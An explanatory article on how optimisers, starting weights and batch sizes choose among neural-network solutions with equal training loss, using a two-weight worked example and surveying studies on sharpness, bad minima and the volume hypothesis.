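# Using training trajectories to choose between models that fit the data equally well

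## Why a training score leaves the choice between solutions open

A training trajectory is the sequence of weights a neural network passes through during training, together with the losses and gradients along the way. Two networks can fit the same training examples equally well and still perform differently on new ones. Researchers study trajectories partly because they might distinguish between such networks when the final training score cannot.

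### The parts of a training run

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a guess at which digit the image shows. The loss measures how wrong that output is on one example. Training loss is the average over the examples used to fit the weights. Test loss is the average over held-out data, which are examples from the same source that a researcher keeps out of training in order to score the model. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) used 50,000 images of handwritten digits for training and another 10,000 for testing, a typical split.

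Training starts from some initial weights, often random, and improves them in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A small enough move in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over every example at every step is expensive, so most training uses a small random batch (64 images in Yu and Morozov's case). This gives stochastic gradient descent, or SGD:

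new weights = old weights − step size × gradient on the batch

The rule that turns gradients into weight changes is the optimiser, and SGD is a simple one. Adam, the usual choice for large language models, rescales the step for each weight separately, using running averages of that weight's past gradients and their squares. Muon, a newer rule, handles a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the size of the update across the matrix's directions. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 trained with it, according to Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*

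The trajectory is the sequence of weights after each training step, starting from step 0. The solution is the final weights together with the function they compute.

### Many solutions, one score

Each training example constrains the weights by requiring the output to match the label. If there are more weights than constraints, the constraints don't fully determine the weights. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that with K weights and N data points, where K is much larger than N, there are locally at least K − N directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss. According to *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018), the lowest-loss solutions usually form a continuous surface of dimension K − N rather than a set of isolated points.

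*The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) counts every output number as a separate constraint and allows that the set of zero-loss solutions may be empty. By this count, a network with 10,000 weights and 1,000 training examples has 9,000 spare dimensions if it outputs one number per example, but none if it outputs ten.

Reaching zero loss also constrains the weights more than stopping at a higher loss does. Suppose two runs both stop at a training loss of 0.1, which is above the minimum. "Loss equals 0.1" is a single equation in all the weights, so it typically removes only one degree of freedom, however many examples there are. Matching two runs on training loss therefore determines very little about either of them.

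Models with the same training loss can make different predictions. Jacobsen and colleagues fitted a network to seven points and then sampled other weight settings with the same minimal loss. The resulting curves all pass through the seven points but differ between and beyond them.

The training algorithm determines which of these solutions a run ends on, whether or not anyone designed it to. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes this as breaking ties between models with equal, minimal training error. Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to reach some solutions and not others that fit equally well. *Deep learning* (2021) calls it a by-product, since nobody wrote it into the loss. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field has judged optimisers too much by speed and too little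 by the solutions they reach.

Sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights shift slightly, might distinguish the tied solutions. Intuitively, a flat solution's loss should rise less when new data moves the loss surface a little. Pascanu and colleagues recount the standard argument that noise from random batches keeps SGD from settling in narrow valleys. They also note a dispute over whether sharpness is defined well enough to support the conclusions people draw from it.

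### An example with two weights

The smallest case that shows all this has one training example and two weights. The input is x = (2, 1), the label is y = 5, and the model is linear, so its prediction is 2w₁ + w₂. Take the loss to be half the squared error:

L = ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 5)²

Every pair of weights on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 has zero training loss. The gradient is the error, 2w₁ + w₂ − 5, multiplied by (2, 1).

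If gradient descent starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the initial error is −5 and the gradient is (−10, −5). The first step therefore lands on (1, 0.5), where the model predicts 2.5, and the second lands on (1.5, 0.75), where it predicts 3.75. The error halves with each step, and the weights converge to (2, 1). The first weight stays twice the second because every gradient is a multiple of the input.

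Suppose the update instead uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Both entries are negative at the start, so both weights rise by the same amount, and they stay equal from then on. Equal weights fit the example when 3w = 5, which gives (5/3, 5/3). With a fixed step of 0.1, the weights reach 1.6, overshoot to 1.7, and then alternate between the two without reaching 5/3. The convergence proof by Qu and colleagues therefore uses steps that shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit.

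Qu and colleagues use sign descent as a simple proxy for Adam. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) proved that Adam itself and two related optimisers, AdaGrad and RMSProp, converge from zero to weights of equal size whenever such weights, with the right signs, can fit the data, as they can in this example. Muon, in the idealised form that Qu and colleagues analyse, converges to (2, 1), as gradient descent does.

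The starting point and the model's parameterisation matter as well as the optimiser. For linear models with a squared loss, gradient descent ends at the zero-loss solution nearest its starting point, whatever the step size or batch size, so long as it converges. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sets out the argument. In this example, moving the start to (0, 2) moves the endpoint to (1.2, 2.6). Changing the parameterisation also changes which solution gradient descent reaches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) analyses gradient descent on the square roots of the weights, from a tiny positive start, and shows that it favours solutions with many zeros. In this example, it tends to (2.5, 0).

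| Training procedure | Final weights | Prediction at (2, 1) | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Sign descent from (0, 0), shrinking steps | (5/3, 5/3) | 5 | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 2) | (1.2, 2.6) | 5 | 2.6 |
| Gradient descent on square roots, from near zero | (2.5, 0) | 5 | 0 |

The true weights determine which of the two runs from (0, 0) predicts better on the new input (0, 1). If the true weights are (2, 1), the correct answer is 1, which gradient descent predicts exactly and sign descent misses by two thirds. If they are (5/3, 5/3), the correct answer is 5/3 and the errors swap, so neither run is better for every target. Both sets of true weights give the label 5 on the one training example, so each run would be the same under either set, and no measurement of the runs could be used to tell which weights are the true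 ones.

Which solution counts as simplest depends on how size is measured. Gradient descent from zero reaches the solution with the smallest Euclidean length (about 2.24, against 2.36 for the equal weights), while sign descent reaches the one whose largest weight is smallest (1.67, against 2). *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020) proves that in linear regression every zero-loss solution is the smallest under some quadratic measure of size. For the equal weights, one such measure is 2w₁² + w₂². Choosing the smallest solution therefore requires a reason for choosing the measure. An optimiser also need not minimise the measure one would expect. Gunasekar and colleagues give a case of steepest descent where the endpoint depends on the step size and misses the smallest-norm solution even as the steps become infinitesimal.

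Sharpness can't distinguish between these solutions either, because changing the weights by (a, b) from any point on the zero-loss line raises the loss by the same amount, ½(2a + b)².

Larger constructions show the same dependence on the target. In *The Marginal Value* (2017), Wilson and colleagues built a classification task in which one feature equals the label, two features are constant, and the rest each appear in a single training example. Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp give equal-sized weights to all the features present in the training set. On a new example, the two constant features outweigh the informative one, so the model classifies everything as positive and gets close to half of the examples wrong. SGD makes no errors on that task. This result does not show that Adam is worse in general. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that SGD leans towards simple solutions while Adam learns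 richer features, and that simplicity can hurt when the data contains spurious features, which predict the label only by accident. Both papers concern spurious features, but they find fault with opposite optimisers. Zhao seems right to caution that an implicit bias is a preference among solutions, and that whether it helps depends on the data and the architecture.

### Cause, evidence and use

Discussions of training trajectories often run together three claims that need different support.

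The causal claim is that the training path produces the difference in test loss. This is true in the two-weight example, where changing only the update rule, with the data, model and starting point fixed, changes the endpoint. Testing the claim in a real network requires the same kind of intervention, but the path's effect is harder to isolate because changing the optimiser usually alters several things at once.

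The evidential claim is weaker in one way, because it requires only that some measurement of the path predict which solution will do better, whether or not the thing measured is a cause. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023), drawing on earlier experiments, notes that features of the optimisation procedure and its trajectory are among the best correlates of performance on new data. Even if the causal claim is true, a given record of training may not show the difference between two runs. Suppose sign descent in the example takes steps of 5/6, 5/12, 5/24 and so on. Its predictions are then 2.5, 3.75, 4.375 and so on, the same as those of gradient descent, so the two runs have identical training losses at every step. Their gradients are also identical, because the gradient here depends on the weights only through the error. Someone who saved the losses and gradients but not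 the weights could not tell the runs apart, though they end at different solutions.

In the example, one labelled point at (0, 1) distinguishes the two candidate targets, while the entire training trajectory does not. The trajectory evidence is therefore not worth having in this case, where held-out data could distinguish them.

Test loss depends only on the final weights and the test examples. Gradient descent follows different sequences of weights from (0, 0) to (2, 1) with step sizes of 0.1 and 0.05, but the final test loss is the same on any data. A trajectory can therefore only be evidence about something that the final weights already determine. *Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators* (2023) splits the final generalisation error (the gap between loss on the whole population and loss on the training set) into the error before training plus a contribution from each update.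 This split is valid, but the sum is still the error at the final weights, and each contribution involves the loss on the whole population, which a training log does not contain.

Training trajectories can be useful because researchers can't always evaluate the final model on suitable new examples. Labels may be so scarce that every example has to go into training, or the available held-out examples may come from a different source than the inputs the model will face. Researchers then have only the training set, and once a network has fitted all of it, the training loss is near zero on every example and no longer distinguishes one solution from another. The loss is more informative earlier in training. The key intuition in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) is that if an update meant to improve predictions on one batch also improves them on many other training examples,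 it will probably improve them on new inputs from the same process. An update that helps only its own batch suggests memorising. Each update therefore tests whether what the model learns from one part of the training set carries over to the rest, but the final training loss doesn't show the results of those tests.

This reasoning fits the case of scarce labels better than the case of a changed source, because it generalizes from some training examples to others and then to new inputs of the same kind. It also needs more than one example, so it does not apply to the two-weight problem, which has no second example for an update to help.

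## Runs with equal training loss and different results on new data

The two-weight example proves that solutions with equal training loss can differ on new inputs. Measuring how much they differ in real networks takes some care, because two runs rarely reach the same training loss at the same time.

### Comparing runs at matched training loss

Researchers usually plot training and test loss against steps or epochs (passes through the training set). A matched-loss plot instead puts training loss on the horizontal axis and test performance on the vertical axis, so each saved checkpoint is a point and each run is a curve. The vertical distance between two curves at the same training loss is the generalisation gap at matched loss. If the curves coincide, the runs differ only in how fast they move along them. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) measures this gap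 in networks trained on several tasks at once and finds that it opens early in training.

Suppose that after ten epochs run A has a training loss of 0.2 and a test loss of 0.5, while run B has a training loss of 0.4 and a test loss of 0.6. If A's test loss was 0.7 when its training loss was 0.4, then B predicts new data better at the same training loss, and A has the lower test loss after ten epochs only because it trains faster.

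Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, measured how far an equal-epoch comparison can mislead. They built an artificial task with three kinds of input: informative inputs that are usually present, informative inputs that are rare, and rare inputs that are only noise. They then varied an exponent p in a generalised form of Adam:

change in weight i = −step size × mᵢ / (vᵢ + ε)^p

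Here mᵢ and vᵢ are Adam's running averages of the weight's gradient and squared gradient, and ε is a small constant. Setting p to 0 gives roughly SGD with momentum, which steps along an average of recent gradients, and setting p to ½ gives roughly Adam.

After equal numbers of epochs, the run with p = 0 had a training loss of about 0.483, and the 95th percentile of its test loss (the level that the worst 5% of test examples exceed) was about 0.910. With p = ½, the training loss was about 0.001 and the 95th percentile was about 3.320. When Zhang and colleagues compared the runs at a training loss near 0.5, the 95th percentile was close to 0.90 for every value of p, so the gap at equal epochs came from how far each run had trained, rather than from Adam-like scaling sacrificing the hardest examples. Raising the step size tenfold produced the same pattern. At a fixed epoch the 95th percentile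 rose from about 1.108 to 2.689, while at a matched training loss of 0.3 it stayed between 1.01 and 1.03.

The training records still differed at matched loss. As p rose from 0 to ½, the optimiser's scaling of noisy inputs relative to the common informative ones rose from 1.00 to about 5.09, and the ratio of the actual weight updates rose from 0.066 to 0.383. Zhang and colleagues explain this using a linear model with squared loss, where the loss depends only on the overall size of the errors, but the gradient also depends on which examples the errors fall on. Two runs can therefore have clearly different trajectories and nearly the same spread of test losses, so a difference in training records doesn't always mean a difference in quality. However, the runs were matched early in training. The run with p = 0 finished at a training loss of 0.483, so the runs can't be compared below that level,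 where the curves might separate.

Poor overlap is a bigger problem in the comparison of SGD with L-BFGS by Yu and Morozov. L-BFGS estimates the curvature of the loss from its recent steps and, in their version, uses all the training images for every update. They trained four small networks from 75 random starts with each optimiser and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. L-BFGS reached much lower training losses than SGD, and in three of the four networks its test loss rose sharply after an early minimum. This is sometimes cited as a case of equally good fits with unequal generalisation, but the fits aren't equal. When Yu and Morozov instead took each run at the epoch where its test loss was lowest, the two optimisers had comparable test losses. (Choosing the epoch on the test images makes both figures a little optimistic.)

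Yu and Morozov also searched for low-loss paths through weight space between 300 random pairs of solutions from each set. The highest loss along the path was lower for SGD than for L-BFGS in every network except an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input. The difference held for the early-stopped solutions too, so solutions with similar test losses can lie in differently shaped parts of the loss surface.

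### Small and large batches

The best-known evidence that networks can fit their training data equally well but perform differently on new data predates these methods. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They ran each setting from five random starts until the loss stopped improving. The data were handwritten digits (MNIST), recorded speech (TIMIT), and small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

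| Network and data | Training accuracy, small batch | Training accuracy, large batch | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 99.66% | 99.92% | 98.03% | 97.81% |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 99.99% | 98.35% | 64.02% | 59.45% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 99.89% | 99.66% | 80.04% | 77.26% |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 89.24% | 87.26% |
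| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 99.56% | 99.88% | 49.58% | 46.45% |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 99.10% | 99.57% | 63.08% | 57.81% |

The deep network on CIFAR-10 is the clearest case. Training accuracy is the same to two decimal places, and the two-point difference in test accuracy is far larger than the variation between random starts (about 0.1 points). On CIFAR-100, the large-batch version of the deep network fitted the training set slightly better but did about five points worse on new images. The speech result is weaker evidence, because the large-batch runs had not fitted the training set as well and differed a good deal from one another.

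These runs match on accuracy, which is a looser standard than matching on loss. Accuracy only counts correct answers, whereas cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, also depends on how much probability the network gives to the correct label. Two networks can both be right on 99.99% of the training images while one has several times the loss of the other. Keskar and colleagues say that large batches usually reach similar training loss, but their tables report accuracy. They found that test accuracy did not peak and then fall in the large-batch runs, so stopping earlier would not have closed the gap.

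Keskar and colleagues attributed the different test results to sharpness. They searched a tiny box around each solution's weights for the highest training loss, and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss. For the deep CIFAR-10 network, with each weight allowed to move by at most 0.001 × (1 + its absolute value), sharpness was about 9% for small batches and 925% for large ones. They thought large batches led to sharper solutions because their noise was too weak to push the weights out of sharp valleys. Test accuracy fell once batches exceeded roughly 500 examples for the shallow CIFAR-10 network and 15,000 for the speech network.

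Later work accepted this observation but disputed the explanation. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) argued that the gap arises because large batches give too few updates, and that adjusting the number of updates can remove it entirely. With 50,000 training images, a batch of 256 gives about 195 updates per epoch, while a batch of 5,000 gives 10. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey that recounts this dispute, describes training on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy. That recipe raised the step size in proportion to the batch size and began with a warm-up period of smaller steps. Large batches therefore don't have to generalise worse. Both explanations attribute the gap to the training procedure, and neither implies that the final training accuracy would have revealed it.

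### Solutions made to generalise badly

Well-fitted solutions may differ by more than two to five points on new data. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) changed only SGD's starting point to try to steer it towards a solution that fits the training data but does poorly on new data. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorised this set, then continued training it on the original images with the correct labels.

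Across four image datasets and four architectures, starting from the memorised labels instead of random weights lowered test accuracy by up to 40%, even though training accuracy on the correct labels was 100% either way in nearly all cases. One architecture, DenseNet, fell slightly short of 100% on some datasets, and its test accuracy dropped less. The following figures are for ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was within a hundredth of a point of 100% in every cell.

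| Method used on the correct labels | Test accuracy from random weights | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| SGD with momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| SGD with a penalty on squared weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| SGD with data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| SGD with augmentation and the penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Each remedy alone undid most of the damage, and any two together removed the effect of the starting point. Data augmentation here means training on randomly cropped and flipped images. The penalty and the augmentation both change what the optimiser minimises, so they unsurprisingly lead away from a complicated memorising solution. Momentum changes only the steps and not the loss, yet it closed nearly the whole gap.

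This is strong evidence for the causal claim, because the runs in the plain SGD row share the same data, architecture and update rule, and the starting weights alone account for the 29-point difference. Liu and colleagues found that runs reached 100% training accuracy equally fast from either starting point, so someone watching only that curve would have had no warning. The distance the weights moved did differ. Under plain SGD, ResNet18 moved 0.95 times the length of its final weight vector from a random start, but only 0.21 times that length from the memorised labels. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that SGD repaired the bad model just enough to fit the new labels.

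With all three remedies in place, the corresponding distance from the memorised labels was 12.4. Liu and colleagues describe this as an escape to a far-off region, but the number is large partly because the unit is the length of the final weight vector. A distance of 12.4 means the starting vector was at least 11.4 times as long as the final one, so much of the movement was the weights shrinking.

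Bad solutions can also be reached from an ordinary training run. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) took the weights at successive points of an ordinary SGD run and continued training from each one on a "poisoned" loss, in which a set fraction of every batch consisted of poisoned examples. This search found a solution that generalised poorly close to every point on the original path, but SGD on the ordinary loss reached none of them. Being near good solutions therefore can't explain why a run avoids bad ones, since it is near bad ones the whole way.

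Training might seldom land on bad solutions, unless something pushes it there, because they occupy a much smaller share of weight space than good ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) tested this by adding wrongly labelled images to subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 (6,000 and 5,000 examples) and estimating the volume of the low-loss region around each solution. The solutions trained with wrong labels also minimised the loss on the original examples, but their regions were typically much smaller. Adding wrongly labelled images equal to about 3% of the original set was enough for a noticeable effect. If volume is the main reason, SGD may matter less than the causal claim implies, because other ways of finding a low-loss solution, such as random search, would also tend to find good ones.

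In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) compared several kinds of solution, all with zero or almost zero training error. Some came from SGD with momentum, others from a variant designed to find flat regions, and others from the random-label start of Liu and colleagues. The flatter solutions predicted new data better, in line with Keskar's account. The usual type of hidden unit, called a ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes many measures of sharpness. To compare the solutions fairly, Pittorino and colleagues therefore rescaled every hidden unit to a standard size before measuring anything.

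### Equal loss from weights of different sizes

Weight size also affects the training loss. Multiplying the weights and biases in a classifier's last layer by ten doesn't change the predicted classes, since the highest score stays highest, but it makes the network more confident. Cross-entropy then falls towards zero on the examples it classifies correctly. A low training loss can therefore come from separating the classes well or merely from large weights.

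In a problem with two classes, the cross-entropy loss on one example is log(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. Suppose that two networks, with their weights scaled to a standard size, have margins of 0.5 and 0.1 on a typical training example. Training then multiplies the first network's scores by 10 and the second's by 50, so both have a margin of 5 and a training loss of 0.0067. Scaling the weights back to the standard size makes the losses differ again, at 0.474 for the first network and 0.644 for the second.

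Networks with the same architecture, settings and training performance can perform differently on test data. *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (2018) finds that when each network's weights are normalised before the loss is computed, the normalised network's training loss has a nearly linear relationship with its test loss. The experiments include MNIST, CIFAR-100 and networks trained on random labels.

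The normalised loss complicates the case for using trajectories because it needs only the final weights and the training set. When it separates two runs with equal training loss, no record of their trajectories is needed. It also suggests that some ties result from how the loss is measured rather than from similarity between the solutions. A measurement taken during training would have to predict results on new data better than the normalised loss does to be worth recording.

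### Solutions that tie on held-out data as well

Ordinary training runs often show no difference in results on new data. Im, Tao and Branson (2016), in *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and a small fully connected one on MNIST. They used five common optimisers, including SGD, Adam and RMSProp, and variants of their own. Each optimiser started from the same weights and used the same batches. Final training accuracy differed somewhat, with SGD lowest and the adaptive methods highest, but test accuracy did not differ between optimisers.

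The optimisers had nonetheless ended in different places. The loss always rose to a high ridge along the lines between their final weights. Switching optimisers late in a run, when training accuracy had almost levelled off, still led to a different endpoint. On average, two of the networks disagreed on the label of about 8% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Each was wrong on about 11%, and two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they could have disagreed on at most about 22%.

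This result is compatible with the 29-point gap of Liu and colleagues, who got that gap by constructing a start that nobody would use in practice. They note that SGD runs from independent random starts tend to generalise equally well. Good training recipes seem to produce solutions of similar quality, and large gaps appear when an experimenter departs from those recipes. The difference between two sensible runs is therefore probably closer to Keskar's few points, or to zero, than to 29 points.

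Changing the random start is enough to change the function. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured disagreement as the fraction of test inputs on which two networks predict different classes:

disagreement = (number of inputs with different predicted labels) / N

Less accurate networks can disagree more often, so Fort and colleagues also divided this figure by the error rate. (The result would be about 0.7 for the networks of Im and colleagues.) They compared checkpoints within a run and final solutions across runs, using CIFAR-10 networks with test accuracies from 64% to 90%. Checkpoints from the same run made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart. Runs from different random starts reached similar accuracy, but their weight vectors were almost at right angles and their predictions differed much more. Perturbing a finished network, or sampling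 weights near its training path, did not reproduce this variety. The same pattern held on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Saving every checkpoint of one run therefore provides little information about the other functions that fit the data equally well.

Runs with equal accuracy here could still differ slightly in loss, but Fort and colleagues review earlier work in which the losses are closer to equal. Independent solutions can be joined by curved paths along which the loss stays low and almost constant while the network's predictions change considerably.

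*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. These models may behave differently on inputs from other sources. If two runs tie on a large test set, a measurement of their training trajectories can help choose between them only if it predicts something other than test loss, such as accuracy on a different population. Evidence that the measurement predicts test loss doesn't establish that it predicts this other property.

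In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four types of network to predict the next day's volatility (how much a share price fluctuates) for companies in the S&P 500 index. They trained each type with three separately tuned optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon) and repeated each of the twelve combinations with 13 random seeds. On a test set of 564,795 observations, only 7 of the 66 pairs of combinations had detectably different average errors after correction for multiple comparisons. A simple linear model with hand-built averages of past volatility had a lower error than any of the networks.

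An undetected difference may still exist, so Cortesi and colleagues also tested whether the errors in each pair were equal to within a stated tolerance. The errors were around 0.58 on a normalised scale. Of the 66 pairs, 31 passed at a tolerance of 0.005 and none passed at 0.001. "Tied" here means that the two errors are close, and how close they are varies from pair to pair.

To separate the effect of the optimiser from chance, they retrained all twelve combinations from three shared sets of starting weights, with the batches in the same order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, predictions from two different optimisers differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as predictions from repeated runs of either one. The exception was Adam against Muon on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. On this task, changing the optimiser usually altered the function more than changing the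 random seed. This tests the optimiser's effect more directly than the earlier work did, though the models were tied on test error, not matched on training loss.

The differences were small next to the errors themselves. Predictions from two optimisers differed by 5.0% to 16.7% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. If two models both have a root-mean-square error of E, and their predictions are a root-mean-square distance D apart, then

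D² = 2E²(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, taking the average error as zero. Even at D = 0.167E, ρ is about 0.986. The two models are wrong in almost the same way on almost every day, because most of the error comes from fluctuations that neither can predict. Averaging their forecasts would lower the mean squared error by D²/4, or about 0.7%.

Differences of this size can still matter when a decision depends on how forecasts rank. Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to sort shares into portfolios by volatility each day. Two fully connected networks, trained with different optimisers, gave portfolios with nearly the same return for the risk taken (Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411, before trading costs), but one required replacing 16.3% of the portfolio each day and the other 10.5%. The backtest includes the years used for training, so these figures are better evidence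 of a difference between the models than of what either would earn. SGD led to the least trading for two of the architectures, and Muon did for the fully connected one.

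## How much of the difference comes from the training path

The comparisons above changed the optimiser, the batch size or the starting weights, but nearly every network was still trained with gradients. A harder test of the causal claim is to find networks that fit the training data without using gradients. If those networks predict new data as well as networks trained by SGD, most of the performance comes from the architecture and the data, and little from the training path.

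### Solutions found by guessing

Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported results of this kind in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). Their simplest method, guess and check, draws all of a network's weights at random and redraws them all until the network classifies every training image correctly. Each guess is independent of the one before, so there is no training trajectory.

Guessing is practical only for very small training sets. Chiang and colleagues used 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. A network this size can fit all the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images.

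One study compared SGD with guess and check by scaling each layer to a standard size, so that large weights could not lower the loss, and then grouping networks into narrow bands of training loss. Within a band, the two methods had nearly the same test accuracy. Without the bands, SGD did much better, because most guessed networks have higher losses. The matched comparison therefore leaves out one effect of the training path, which is that SGD reaches low-loss solutions that guessing rarely finds.

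Chiang and colleagues also tried two gradient-free methods that can handle more data, using up to 1,000 images in ten classes. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random changes near the best weights found so far. Both had test accuracy similar to SGD's. Both methods also improve a solution step by step, so they have trajectories too. Chiang and colleagues accept that these experiments don't directly support their explanation of the guessing results.

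### Why a random solution might be a good one

According to the volume hypothesis, among weights that fit the training data, those that predict new data well take up far more volume than those that predict it badly. A random guess lands in a region of weight space with probability proportional to the region's volume. If this hypothesis is right, drawing weights at random until some fit the training data (guess and check) would usually find a good solution.

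The training set contributes to this. A network that errs on a fraction ε of new inputs classifies n independent training examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If such networks make up a share V(ε) of weight space, then on average the share that also fits the training set is

V(ε) × (1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose that networks with a 20% error rate are a million times as common as networks with a 2% error rate. Among networks that fit 32 training examples, those with 20% error still outnumber those with 2% error by about 1,500 to one. With 100 examples, the networks with 2% error are more common by about 650 to one. The architecture sets V, and each extra example increases the proportion of low-error networks among those that fit the data.

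Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random solutions can generalise in deep ReLU networks. They consider a network W units wide and D layers deep, and draw its weights uniformly from all the settings, within fixed limits, that fit n examples to a tolerance τ. Suppose a smaller network, w wide and d deep, approximates the true function to within τ/2. With high probability, the random network then misses the true function by more than τ on at most a fraction of new inputs of order

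wdWD / n

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The reason is that a small network fits inside a large one in an enormous number of ways, so the large network has a great volume of weights that compute nearly the same function.

For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the product wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. The bound can therefore become useful with far fewer examples than weights. But it is only an upper limit on the error of a random solution, so SGD could still do better.

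### The reply of Peleg and Hein

Peleg and Hein (2024) argue in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that Chiang and colleagues' choice of starting weights put SGD at a disadvantage. Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network and produce large scores, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, the cross-entropy loss is already close to zero, the gradients are tiny, and SGD almost stops.

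Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 fitted networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With starting weights of a more usual size, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer leaves a guessed network's classifications unchanged.

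In this comparison, the share of SGD's performance attributable to the path depends on the baseline. Choosing between the two digits at random would give about 50% accuracy, so guessed networks achieve roughly 70% of SGD's improvement over chance. But SGD's error rate is 3.7%, against 17.2% for guess and check, so SGD makes less than a quarter as many errors as guessed networks.

Properly trained SGD networks have much lower normalised losses than guessed ones, which makes comparing them at the same loss nearly impossible. Peleg and Hein got some overlap by stopping SGD after one epoch. At the same normalised loss, the SGD networks still had higher average test accuracy. This contradicts the original finding, which also compared networks at the same normalised loss.

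Peleg and Hein then varied the size of LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, with up to 32 training images. Widening the network improved SGD's test accuracy but left that of guess and check mostly unchanged. The probability that a random guess fits the training set also stayed the same. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD. When layers were added, guessed networks got worse, and networks trained with SGD got worse or did not improve, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

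Chiang and colleagues found that guessed networks, whose weights are drawn at random until they fit the training data, improve with width at a given normalised loss. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the normalisation, which divides the scores by the product of the layers' weight norms and so isn't comparable across widths. When they divided instead by an estimate of how steeply the scores change with the input, the trend reversed. They also found that average test accuracy over all guessed networks changes little with width. This result is more reliable because it needs no normalisation.

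The effect of depth is less settled. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which a product of matrices stands in for the layers of a network. It proves that guess and check gets worse with width but better with depth. Peleg and Hein limit their conclusion about depth to small training sets, and expect that more depth could help guess and check if there were enough data.

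### What happens with more data

Many poor classifiers can fit sixteen images by luck. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that this explains why the evidence conflicts. Yang and colleagues, whose work they review, estimated volumes for larger training sets and often found that typical low-loss networks generalise as well as networks from highly tuned SGD, or better. But in one of Yang and colleagues' examples, this advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

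Pakman and colleagues studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes, taken from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, which makes volume a count of weight settings. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, which gives far too many settings to list, so they estimated g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

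The method, called Wang–Landau sampling, is a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. It accepts a move from a network with accuracies (A, Q) to one with accuracies (A′, Q′) with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

using the current estimate of g. After each step it raises the estimate for the accuracies of the network it is at, which pushes the walk towards rarer combinations. When the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to the true counts, up to a common factor. The walk then repeats with smaller adjustments.

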